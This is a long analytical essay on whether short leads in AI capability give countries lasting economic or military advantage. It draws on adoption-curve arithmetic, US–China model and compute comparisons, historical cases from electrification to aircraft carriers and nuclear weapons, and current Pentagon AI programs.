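Suppose two countries adopt AI along the same S-shaped path, one of them L years after the other. Adoption here means the share of possible uses in which AI is working and the complementary investment is finished. It rises slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again near the end. The usual formula for such a path is the logistic curve,

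A(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − m))),

where A(t) is adoption at time t, m is the date when adoption reaches one half, and k sets how steep the curve is. If a country takes T years to go from 10 to 90 percent adoption, then k = 4.39 ÷ T.

The follower reaches one half L years later, at m + L. The gap between the countries is widest midway between those two dates, when it equals

largest gap = tanh(kL ÷ 4).

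The function tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is almost equal to its input when the input is small, and it never exceeds 1. For a short lead, the largest gap is therefore about 1.1 × L ÷ T. For a lead of six months, and assuming that full adoption raises a country's output by half, the results are:

| Years from 10% to 90% adoption (T) | Largest gap in adoption | Largest gap in output, as a share of the starting level | Time the gap stays above half its peak |
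|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 points | 3% | 8 years |
| 3 | 18 points | 9% | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 50 points | 25% | 11 months |

In the ten-year case, the leader's lead never grows much beyond a year of ordinary American productivity growth. In the one-year case, half of the leader's economy is using AI by the time 10 percent of the follower's is.

The leader's total extra output is the same in all three cases. The follower gets every benefit six months late, so over the whole rollout it misses half a year of the full gain, or about a quarter of one year's starting output. A slow rollout spreads the leader's extra output over a decade or more, while a fast one concentrates it in about a year, when the leader could do more with it.

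Raising output by half is a generous assumption compared with most of the forecasts described earlier, but even a far larger effect would not make the ten-year case decisive. If full adoption multiplied output by ten, the gap between the two countries would peak at about half of their starting output. Both would by then be producing more than five times their starting output, so the leader would be only about 9 percent ahead.

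By the same calculation, a long wait does not by itself shrink the gap, which weakens the argument from slow payoffs. Suppose each country had to prepare for twenty years after getting the technology and then adopted it within one year. The follower would still be six months late and fall 50 points behind. A wait helps the follower only if it ends for both countries on the same date, for example when some missing technology becomes available to everyone. Otherwise the gap stays small only if adoption itself rises slowly.

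The rise in electric motors' share of factory power between 1899 and 1929 corresponds to a T of about 30 years, so a six-month lead would have been worth less than 2 points. The growth in Canadian businesses' use of AI from 2024 to 2026 fits a T of about 7 years, which would make the same lead worth at most about 8 points. The Canadian estimate is only a rough guide, because two years of early growth are a weak basis for predicting the rest of the curve and the figures count businesses that have barely started using AI.

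### How long leads are now

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI models into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, the group reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Five points is about four months of progress at the recent rate. But OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied the record within days, too soon for almost any business to have reorganized around Fable 5.2.

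Both companies are American, so this contest has little bearing on the lead over China. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3. An American model, GPT-5.4 Pro, had first passed that score in March, a little over four months earlier. Given Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K3's score, the lag could be anywhere from about three months to seven.

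*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) is the newest comparison and uses a different index. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on its developer's computers. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro for download on November 4, it matched a score that a closed model had first reached 64 days earlier. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because Kimi was still the best open-weight model. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day and drops when someone releases a better open-weight model, so an estimate can change by months depending on the date.

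Open-weight models matter here because a country with enough chips can use them without having a leading AI company of its own. Epoch AI put their average lag behind closed models at four months in the first part of 2026, or 8 points on its index. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months; the figures differ because scores rise in jumps, which always makes converting points to months rough. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open ones can, and that this amounts to a lag of 4.4 months.

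Estimates of the lead depend heavily on the test used. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on those whose questions are private. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not, so the longer lag may be closer to the truth. Caixin Global (2026) and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) report that the best Chinese models score only about 3 percent below the best American ones, but the scores don't show whether that gap would take a month to close or a year.

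American policy may now be lengthening the lead. In November, new rules restricted Chinese companies' access to data centers abroad, and OpenAI and Anthropic made it harder to train rival models on their models' answers (distillation). The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that these measures are delaying major Chinese releases. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag could reach nine months.

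Using these leads in the formula gives the following gaps in adoption:

| Lead | Where the figure comes from | Largest gap if T is 10 years | If T is 3 years | If T is 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out | 2 points | 6 points | 18 points |
| 4 months | Kimi K3 at release | 4 points | 12 points | 35 points |
| 9 months | Possible effect of the new restrictions | 8 points | 27 points | 68 points |
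| 14 months | Largest US–China gap from 2023 to 2025 | 13 points | 40 points | 86 points |
| 24 months | The most that Anthropic hopes for | 22 points | 62 points | 98 points |

If adoption takes ten years, even the longest of these leads leaves a gap of 22 points, worth 11 percent of starting output. That would be a substantial economic advantage, but far short of dominance. If adoption takes only a year, a nine-month lead has a much larger effect, so for leads of this size, adoption speed matters more than the exact number of months.

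All these measurements cover publicly available models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. This makes no difference to ordinary businesses, which can't start adopting a model before its release, but it matters more for uses that a company or government keeps to itself. The table also treats each lead as fixed, so it leaves out faster research that might lengthen the lead and early gains that might compound.

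### Unequal computing power

The calculation assumes that both countries eventually use AI equally. But running AI models takes chips, and a country short of them can match the leader's best model and still be unable to run enough copies.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, has computing power equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range from 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, worked out how much electricity the buildings could use, and estimated which chips were inside from Huawei's sales. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, has about 14 times as much computing power. They expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

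Comparing two sites could mislead if China spread its chips over many smaller ones. Chip production is a broader measure, and it shows an even larger gap. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei is mainly short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

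However, besides relying on Huawei, Chinese companies can rent foreign computers over the internet. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports an estimate that this gives them access to the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A million is about twelve times the capacity of Horinger. The estimate dates from October, and the November restrictions target this kind of access. Parrack's figure, that the United States has about nine times China's total AI computing capacity, is therefore a better guide to the overall difference than a comparison of either the two data centers or the two chipmakers.

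A shortage of chips could matter much more than a short lead. Suppose the follower has enough computing power for only half of the uses in which AI would pay off. After both rollouts, the leader's output is 50 percent above its starting level and the follower's is 25 percent above. This 25-point gap is as large as the widest gap from a six-month lead in a one-year rollout, and it lasts until the follower gets more chips. Slow adoption doesn't prevent the gap, but it gives the follower years to build chip factories before the shortage begins to limit its economy.

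A country with a ninth of the chips could get more than a ninth of the benefit. It would presumably use them first where they are worth most, as Triplett thinks companies did with early computers, and more efficient models would let it do more with the same chips. The American advantage is also smaller in practice if companies use many of their chips to train new models or serve customers abroad. We can't tell from the chip counts alone whether China would lose half of AI's benefits or a tenth of them.

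### When the follower adopts faster

The two countries may also adopt the technology at different speeds. Suppose the leader needs ten years to go from 10 to 90 percent adoption, and the follower, which reaches 10 percent six months later, needs only seven. The follower is never more than 3 points behind. It overtakes the leader after about 20 months, when both are at 19 percent, and about four years later it is 17 points ahead. In this example, a moderate difference in adoption speed matters about three times as much as a six-month lead in the technology.

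This supports Graylin and the other skeptics who think Washington pays too much attention to the best model and too little to how it is used. Britain's late but fast electrification is a precedent. But faster adoption could just as well favor the leader. If American companies get the best models first and reorganize around them sooner, the gap will be larger than the tables suggest.

### Contests with a threshold

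Averages are a poor guide to contests in which one side either succeeds or fails, such as an intelligence agency's attempt to break into a network. Suppose a military network can resist every attacker below a certain level of skill, and the leader's AI reaches that level six months before the follower's. For those six months the leader can get in and the follower cannot, whether the rest of the economy takes one year or thirty to adopt AI, so this advantage depends only on L.

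The relevant lead is then the lead in that skill, which may differ from the general lead. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that the best open-weight model for hacking and related work, from the Chinese company Z.ai, trails closed models by six to seven months. The average gap across all skills is four months. A government with access to an unreleased model might be further ahead.

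A threshold can also make a lead worthless. If the network is so well protected that neither country's AI can break in, six months' more progress may change nothing. A better model also adds little once both countries can break in. The defender can raise the threshold by using AI to find and repair flaws, as the makers of Firefox did. A successful break-in is decisive only if it also prevents retaliation.

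## Did early leads in electrification give countries a lasting industrial advantage?

A country could lead in electricity by inventing the equipment, manufacturing it, supplying cheap power or running its factories on it, and countries differed in which of these they did well. In Britain, Michael Faraday discovered the principle of the generator in 1831, and Charles Parsons built the first practical steam turbine in 1884. Turbines later helped American power stations cut their costs, while British factories were slow to electrify. Germany had some of the largest makers of electrical equipment. The United States led in power networks and, at first, in putting motors into factories.

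Some of these leads lasted fifteen years or more, so they had a much better chance of becoming permanent than a six-month lead in AI.

### Britain caught up in motors but not in productivity

David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, extended their study of American factories to Britain and Japan. Before 1914, Britain got its electricity from many small local companies, and only the Northeast had large power stations serving a whole region. American utilities built regional networks much earlier, especially in the Midwest, and overtook factories' own generators around 1914–17. Parliament set up Britain's Central Electricity Board only in 1926, but most of the national grid went up between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, British factories used electric power about as widely as American ones.

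David and Wright think Britain moved quickly because, as a follower, it could import a well-developed technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. A British owner in 1930 could copy the factory layouts that Americans had taken decades to work out.

British productivity improved too. In every group of manufacturing industries, factories needed less capital per unit of output in 1937 than in 1924, which is what we would expect if electrification was helping. TFP also grew faster after 1929, when the grid was going up, than in the five years before. But the improvement was much smaller than the American one:

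| Growth in manufacturing TFP per year | Before the surge | During the surge | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.2% (1909–19) | 5.3% (1919–29) | just under 2% (1929–37) |
| Japan | 2.2% (1908–20) | 4.3% (1920–30) | 2.2% (1930–38) |
| Britain | 0.6% (before 1914) | 1.9% (1924–37) | – |

If British TFP had grown by 1.9 percent a year throughout the 1920s, American manufacturing TFP would still have risen by about 39 percent relative to it over the decade (1.053^10 ÷ 1.019^10 ≈ 1.39). From 1929 TFP grew at similar rates in the two countries, so British factories stopped falling further behind but did not make up the loss.

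Electric motors alone probably did not cause this gap. Economists attribute between a quarter and a half of the American surge to electrification, or about 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points of growth a year. British growth sped up by 1.3 points from all causes combined. Electricity may therefore have helped the two countries by more similar amounts than the totals suggest, and much of the difference must have come from something else.

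### War, wages, schools and markets

The First World War is an obvious possible explanation for the difference between the United States and Britain. The United States escaped damage, while Britain lost export markets and then overvalued the pound, which made its goods expensive abroad. The war may also have exaggerated the American surge. David and Wright suggest that it delayed the reorganization of American factories, so some of the growth of the 1920s came from changes that would otherwise have happened earlier.

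Rising wages alone cannot explain the difference. Between 1913 and 1924, manufacturers' real labor costs rose by about 4.5 percent a year in both the United States and Britain. American companies responded with a huge jump in productivity and British ones with a modest improvement. David and Wright think American managers were better prepared because they had long dealt with high wages and many had already begun to change how they hired and organized workers.

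The United States had also greatly expanded its high schools in the decades before the 1920s, in time to supply the workers that electrified factories needed. These workers had to read instructions, do arithmetic, learn a series of new routines and perform them reliably, and a high school diploma was a good sign that they could. Few needed to understand electricity. In Britain, the old apprenticeships were declining, and no new system of technical schooling replaced them.

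Market size probably mattered too. The United States had more than twice Britain's population, so an American company could make long runs of one product for customers at home. These influences are hard to separate because they reinforced one another, and two countries are too few to tell how much each contributed.

### Japan electrified with borrowed technology

Japanese cotton spinners were using electric motors by 1903. Like American factories, they began with group drive, then moved to a motor on every machine as Japanese companies produced more small motors in the 1920s. Although Japan had borrowed all the technology, the economist Ryoshin Minami, whose work David and Wright use, found that by 1930 the country had gone further than the United States in switching its factories to electric power.

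Small workshops had a lot to gain from electrification. Many weavers could never justify the cost of a steam engine, but a small electric motor let them replace hand looms with power looms. When two large companies tried to dominate Japan's match market in the 1920s, the small match factories survived by installing German-designed machines that they could run profitably on small motors.

Minami estimates that total factor productivity in Japanese manufacturing grew by 2.9 percent a year from 1908 to 1938, slightly faster than the American average of 2.5 percent for about the same period. Older estimates show Japanese growth slowing in the 1920s instead of speeding up. David and Wright prefer Minami's figures, which allow for changes in working hours and in how fully factories used their equipment. Even by those figures, Japanese productivity was still far below the American level in 1938,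 because it had started much lower.

### Leading industries or widespread use?

Britain and Japan both caught up in the use of motors, yet the United States remained the leading industrial economy. One explanation is that it dominated the most important new industries. The political scientist Daniel Drezner summarized this leading-sector account by saying that great powers had risen through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors," as quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*. The usual examples are cotton and steam engines for Britain, and electricity and chemicals for the period after 1870.

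Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues against this in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He thinks a country gains an advantage by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy better than its rivals do. This depends more on having many competent engineers than a few brilliant inventors, so Ding emphasizes "skill infrastructure," the schools and programs that train engineers, such as the British mechanics' institutes that offered evening lectures during the first industrial revolution. In *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, an interview with Schneider and Hauser (2023), he says that revolutionary technologies often took four or five decades to spread and have their full effect.

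Ding's main American example is the system of making goods from standard, interchangeable parts, which spread from one product to another, including sewing machines and bicycles, between about 1870 and 1914. Land-grant universities across the country trained mechanical engineers and had close links with American industry. In those years the United States overtook Britain in efficiency as well as size. Most American factory machinery did not yet run on electricity, so electric motors can't have caused much of that change. Electrification enlarged a productivity lead that the United States already had.

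Germany is a useful test of the leading-sector account because it was strong in the industries that the account emphasizes. By 1914, Siemens and AEG were among the world's largest makers of electrical equipment, and German chemical companies were famous for their discoveries. But this strength was not enough to make Germany the leading economy. The United States took that position, and David and Wright note that during the 1920s it widened its already large lead in labor productivity over both Germany and Britain. One reason may be that equipment makers export, so customers in other countries get much of the benefit, as the Japanese match factories did from German designs.

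This favors Ding, but only moderately. The United States had giant equipment makers, General Electric and Westinghouse, so its success fits both accounts. Germany had also lost a war and gone through hyperinflation, which makes the 1920s an unfair comparison. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply by Ding, Victor Seow mentions Germany's robust scientific and educational institutions, which did not bring it the lead in productivity. Ding has to argue that Germany had excellent research at the top but was held back by weaker links to practical engineering.

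That argument would be more convincing if Ding had specified in advance which kind of training works. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen criticize him for not doing so, and he agrees that he hasn't. Drezner is persuaded by Ding that scholars have paid too much attention to leading industries, but objects that the theory is useful mainly in hindsight, because nobody can be sure beforehand which technologies will be general-purpose. He also points out that if Ding is right, the process that decides a contest between great powers begins decades before anyone sees the outcome.

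Japan's later challenge to the United States gives Ding stronger support. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, recalls that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan would overtake them through consumer electronics and semiconductors. Japan did win much of the market in both, and its TFP reached about 90 percent of the American level but stalled in the 1990s. Ding argues that this happened because Japan trained too few software engineers and so was slower to put computers to use across its economy, though he accepts that fiscal and monetary policy also played a part.

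David Kang, another reviewer, thinks population is a simpler explanation. Japan had far fewer people, so it could match the American economy only by becoming far more productive per person, which nobody expected. Ding replies that he measures power by size and efficiency together, and that Japan's total output did reach 71 percent of America's in the early 1990s. Population can explain the gap in total output, but not why Japan's productivity stopped catching up. Ding's claim is also narrower than his book's title suggests. In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, he said that the book examines how new technology could have given Britain the economic lead, if technology was the main cause, and does not offer an overall explanation of why Britain became a great power.

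### A head start that lasted a century

Comparisons between countries will always leave some doubt, because countries differ in so many ways. Districts within one country share a currency, foreign policy and wars, so *The Long-run Gains from the Early Adoption of Electricity* (Brey, 2021) compares 178 districts of Switzerland, which had adopted more electricity than any other country by about 1900.

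Swiss power stations then ran on water because imported coal was too expensive, and people had to use the electricity close to where they generated it. Even in 1901, the longest transmission line was only 35 kilometers. A district could therefore electrify early only if it had suitable streams. Government engineers later mapped more than a thousand suitable sites, many of them on steep, rocky streams that had been of little economic use before because old watermills could not exploit so much power.

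Brey used this map as an instrumental variable, the same method used in the study of AI in American factories. After adjusting for major differences in geography, districts with better sites were no richer or more industrial than others in 1880. They also had not been developing faster over the previous twenty years. So if they pulled ahead afterward, early electricity is the likely reason.

Districts with more electricity early on did pull ahead. In a district with one standard deviation more electricity per person by 1900, manufacturing's share of employment rose by 2.7 percentage points more than in a comparable district. The difference was 3.9 points by 1941 and still 3.3 points in 2011. Average income in 2010 was also about 4 percent higher.

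The head start in electricity itself had disappeared long before. Long-distance lines spread rapidly after 1900, and the share of Swiss firms with access to electricity rose from 5 percent in 1895 to 94 percent in 1937. By 1929, factories in the early districts did not use detectably more electricity per worker than those elsewhere, although this estimate is imprecise.

Brey thinks the advantage lasted because early electricity led people to invest in education and new ideas. Schoolchildren in the early districts soon did better at the top end, especially in mathematics, and those districts went on to register more patents. In *Sparking Knowledge*, the published version of the study, Brey (2025) considers other explanations, including population growth and physical capital accumulation, and finds no evidence for them.

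The chemical company Lonza started in 1897 in Gampel, a village that had 421 inhabitants in 1880. It built its own hydroelectric stations because making calcium carbide took a lot of power. The village council founded the first secondary school in the area. Neighboring councils showed no interest, even though the Swiss state would have paid 30 percent of the cost. Lonza's plant in Gampel closed in 1964, but in 2008 the village still had an unusually industrial and highly skilled workforce.

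The size of these effects is uncertain. The instrumental-variable estimate of the early shift out of farming is about twice as large as the estimate from a simple comparison of districts, and it is compatible with a shift of 1 to 5.5 percentage points. In the simple comparison, the manufacturing advantage also disappears in the mid-twentieth century. Brey argues that the simple comparison understates the effect because disputes over water rights held back power stations in the places that were industrializing fastest. That is plausible, but the evidence for a century of stronger manufacturing then depends on using the map of streams as an instrument.

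The Swiss results also give the leading-sector account some support. By 1975, the districts that electrified early had a larger share of their workers in chemicals and textiles, but a smaller share in machinery and watchmaking. Their lasting advantage in manufacturing came from a few specialized industries rather than from better use of electricity across industries. This doesn't refute Ding's theory, which is about whole countries, but it suggests that an early start can determine where an industry settles.

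Other regional studies have mixed results on whether early adopters stay ahead. As described earlier, energy-intensive industries near American hydropower plants kept their early advantage until 1940. But Brey cites research finding that the French areas with the most steam engines in the 1860s later fell behind. In another study he cites, electrifying rural America between 1930 and 1960 helped farms and suburbs but did little for other local businesses. Brey points out that steam and electricity were already mature technologies by then, so these two cases may be weak evidence about pioneers.

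Switzerland as a whole may have benefited too. The Economic History Society's *Why is Switzerland so rich?* reports that the Swiss economy began growing considerably faster than those of other industrializing countries around the time it adopted electricity. But its early lead in electricity did not make Switzerland a great power.

### Which leads lasted, and for how long

The United States led Britain in power supply by about fifteen to twenty years, counting from when American utilities overtook factories' own generators to when most of the British grid was built. This gave American factories a lead in using motors, but British factories had caught up by the end of the 1930s. Japan closed the same gap by 1930. Followers could catch up because they could buy the equipment, build the power lines and copy existing factory layouts.

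The American lead in productivity lasted longer. It existed before 1914, grew in the 1920s and was still there in the late 1930s. But it began before factories had electrified, and much of its growth probably came from schools, management and a large home market, which Britain could not import as it could electric motors.

The Swiss districts are the best evidence that an early start with electricity can itself have lasting effects. For up to twenty years, their neighbors could not get the technology at all, and the districts used that time to build schools and attract new industries. A country with a six-month lead in AI would have much less time to do the same before its rivals had the same models. After more than a century, the districts' advantage was about 4 percent of income.

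## Do military gains also wait for reorganization?

Armed forces could benefit from AI sooner than companies, because a general can order changes that a manager would have to negotiate, and an army doesn't need customers. But an army can go for decades without finding out whether its methods work against a serious enemy, while a company learns within months if its customers are leaving.

### Money and organization

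In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposes adoption-capacity theory to explain which armed forces benefit from an innovation, and how soon. He argues that using an innovation takes both money and organizational change, such as new training, new careers for officers and new ways of fighting. If most rivals can manage both, the innovation spreads quickly and its inventor has little time to benefit; otherwise, the advantage lasts longer.

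| Innovation | Money needed | Organizational change needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Low | The gap between major powers and other states widened |
| Carrier warfare | Very high | High | Most navies gave up competing, sided with the United States, or relied on submarines and missiles |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Al-Qaeda adopted it, but some successful older groups did not |

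A radical innovation can also help newcomers. The British battleship *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany fell behind at first, then gained on Britain because it had no large, outdated fleet to rebuild or abandon. The older American factories that lost most from adopting AI had a problem similar to Britain's.

An organization's ability to change is hard to measure in advance. Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups as a sign of how rigid they were, but critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF argue that size would be a better sign. So two analysts making predictions about AI could agree with the theory and still disagree about which army is more adaptable.

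### Three navies with similar ships

Aircraft carriers show how long reorganization can take. Jones (2026) writes in *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* that the American, British and Japanese navies had similar technology for flying aircraft from ships between the world wars, but differed in how well they learned to use it. Britain had an early lead. But according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2024), the Royal Air Force controlled Britain's naval aircraft and gave them very little money, so the navy entered World War II with a small force of rather bad planes.

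Daily routines mattered too. The British preferred to stow aircraft in the hangar below deck, while American crews parked most of theirs on the flight deck, which let each ship carry more. The Americans also put up a barrier to stop any landing plane that missed the arresting wires. Hitting the barrier usually damaged the propeller, but the Americans accepted this because they could land planes much faster (Naval Gazing, 2025).

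Lockhart (2018) points out in *Naval Aviation Development in World War II* that the US Navy also relied heavily on experiments and exercises. In a 1929 exercise, the carrier *Saratoga* staged a surprise attack on the Panama Canal. In 1932, the *Lexington* carried out a mock air raid on Pearl Harbor, almost ten years before Japan's real attack. The official reports on these exercises focused on what had gone wrong, and the navy kept planning for a decisive battle between battleships. As late as 1939, Admiral Ernest King warned in his guidance against using carriers for sustained attacks.

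The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor left carriers as the US Navy's main offensive weapon in the Pacific before the navy had worked out how to use them together. At Midway in June 1942, the navy won a decisive victory despite poor coordination between its squadrons. Later that year, in the fighting around Guadalcanal, its carriers operated alone or in loose pairs, with no standard formation and unreliable radio control of their fighters. Japan sank the *Wasp* and the *Hornet* and badly damaged the *Enterprise*, whose captain reported that "what is urgently needed is a sound doctrine."

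In March 1943 King's staff circulated an analysis of these failures. Rear Admiral Frederick Sherman proposed putting several carriers in one tight formation and coordinating their takeoffs and landings. The Pacific Fleet issued a new common doctrine in mid-1943, so commanders could move a carrier from one group to another without retraining its crew. By early 1944 the navy had a fast carrier force, Task Force 58, that could send a continuous flow of aircraft against a target while radar operators directed the fighters defending the ships.

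The navy therefore developed a mature way of fighting with carriers fifteen years after the raid on the Panama Canal, but only about fifteen months after its worst losses. The war sped up the change by removing the battleships and showing which ideas failed. It also brought many new ships and better aircraft, which older histories give most of the credit. Jones replies that Japan started the war with better carrier aircraft and more experienced pilots, and lost because it trained too few replacements and adapted too slowly. This is good evidence that better machines were not enough to win, though it doesn't show that American doctrine mattered more than American shipbuilding.

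### Electricity changed armed forces broadly and late

A carrier is a single kind of weapon, and AI has far more uses. Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue in *Engines of Power* that electricity is a better comparison. In their theory, a general-purpose technology changes armed forces through many uses, most of them unglamorous, and by helping industry produce more weapons. Both effects take decades. Countries benefit most if their civilian economy already has many engineers who know the technology.

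Militaries used electricity for searchlights, telegraphs, radios and equipment for aiming guns. People at the time mostly expected other uses. One magazine predicted in 1911 that by 1950 waves of electricity would destroy everything in their path for hundreds of miles. The British navy introduced electric firing of guns in the early 1870s, but by 1914 only about half of its battle fleet had centrally directed firing. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had radios in 1900, but the German air force did not have a full set until 1938. The US Navy took about fifteen years to adopt radio fully, partly because captains disliked a device that let people on land give them orders.

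Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia to test whether civilian industry matters for military gains. In 1904, the Russian military became the first to jam enemy radio signals in combat, and it had excellent electric mines. But Russia imported much of its electrical equipment and had few electrical engineers. At Tannenberg in 1914, its armies had so few telephones and so little skill with codes that the Germans could listen to their marching orders. The Germans took 100,000 prisoners. Russia did much better with submarines, which needed only a small group of specialists, so general backwardness cannot fully explain its failure with electricity.

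If AI keeps to electricity's timetable, Ding and Dafoe expect its main military effects to take until around the 2050s. They acknowledge that one historical case can't establish a general rule. The delay is also long partly because they date the transformation to when the technology has spread across a wide range of military uses, which is bound to be late. Their history includes much earlier payoffs. The telegraph helped Prussia mobilize and win in 1870, and Britain's interception of German naval radio in the First World War was, by one assessment they quote, the most important single factor in defeating the U-boats. One military use of a technology can therefore affect a war before the technology has spread to most of the others.

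### The atomic bomb mattered at once

Nuclear weapons are the main exception to the pattern of long delays. The United States tested the first one on July 16, 1945, and destroyed Hiroshima three weeks later. Inventing the bomb took years and a vast amount of money, but once it existed, the United States could deliver it with a modified version of an existing bomber and didn't have to retrain an army first. Horowitz notes that even crude nuclear weapons are enormously powerful, so a country could benefit from them long before it had a good theory of how to use them.

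The American nuclear monopoly lasted until the Soviet test of August 29, 1949, about eight times as long as a six-month lead. American officials tried to use it to win concessions. At one meeting, Secretary of State James Byrnes told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that if he kept stalling, Byrnes would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket. Molotov responded with jokes of his own. *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, from American Foreign Relations, interprets them as a signal that the threat would not work. Gregg Herken's *The winning weapon* (1988) examines why American diplomats could not use the monopoly to make the Soviets capitulate.

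One reason is that Molotov could reasonably doubt that the United States would use the bomb over a diplomatic dispute. Another is that defeating the Soviet Union would have taken much more than destroying two cities. The United States would have needed many bombs, bases within range and trained crews, but it had only about a dozen bombs in mid-1947, and Congress was demanding lower military spending and a quick demobilization. Building a force that could disarm a continental power required many complementary investments, although the first use of the bomb had required few.

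The Americans also misjudged how long their nuclear lead would last. A 1946 paper published by the State Department correctly warned that American preeminence "will wane with the passage of time," but Truman's advisers thought a Soviet bomb was a generation away. A government that overestimates how long its AI lead will last could put off using it until it is gone.

### Armed forces are adopting AI quickly

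Small drones in Ukraine show how fast two armies can adapt during a war. Each side learned to jam the radio signals that controlled the other's drones. In 2024 Russia began flying some drones on long fiber-optic cables, which jamming can't affect, and Ukraine soon did the same. Ukraine also created a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems that year. New methods spread within months, but the other side copied or countered them almost as quickly, so a lead in drones seldom lasted long enough to change the course of the war.

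The American military has taken longer with AI for targeting. The Pentagon's Project Maven first sent software to Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017 (Shabibi 2026, *Maven's dawn*). The software picked out people and vehicles in drone video. Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which combines drone video, radar, satellite images and other intelligence. A contract in May 2024 was meant to extend the system to thousands of users at five major commands (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*).

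The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026. The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February, and by September the system had more than 100,000 users (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The pattern resembles the history of aircraft carriers, which progressed slowly for years in peacetime and changed rapidly once a major war began.

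Newer AI can spread faster by using what was already set up for older systems. Anthropic's Claude, which is several years newer than Project Maven, worked inside the Maven Smart System during the Iran campaign, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The data feeds, secure networks and trained staff were already there. This somewhat supports Anthropic's expectation that governments will field new abilities within weeks, at least when an army can put a better model into a system it already uses.

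But an army can lose access to its own country's best models. Anthropic did not want the Pentagon to use its technology for autonomous weapons or surveillance, and in February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it by the end of September. In late August a judge ruled that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully in labeling the company a supply-chain risk (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok*).

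Office work has changed even faster than targeting. The Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil, a secure website for commercial chatbots, in December 2025, and by September it had 1.7 million users out of about 3 million employees. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that a report to Congress that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time could now take five, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that another official called an AI-assisted report his team's best in five years. These are officials' anecdotes about their own program, and the work is mostly routine paperwork.

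The launch also shows how little preparation such a tool needs. Some employees first learned of it from a pop-up, and people in one office wondered whether hackers had sent it. Yet Stiles and Netessine (2025), in *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, expect the full rollout to take years. They estimate that generative AI could raise the military's output by as much as 17 percent with 2025 technology, but nobody has measured such a gain.

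Officials name computing power as one of their biggest obstacles. The Pentagon can't train a model on secret data in a commercial data center, so it has asked for close to $30 billion for supercomputers and other computing infrastructure. Training people is another bottleneck. By June, 50,000 had signed up for courses and others were on a waiting list. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based on interviews with national security experts, reports that former Navy Secretary Richard Danzig thinks the military effect of AI depends mostly on how well organizations absorb it.

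### Faster decisions have not settled the war with Iran

The clearest military benefit so far is speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. The US military struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. We can't tell from these totals how many it would have hit without AI. Officials and analysts also describe AI's role differently. Michael said that people still drew up the target lists "independent of AI" and used AI to choose when to strike, but The Washington Institute describes a system that also identified and prioritized targets.

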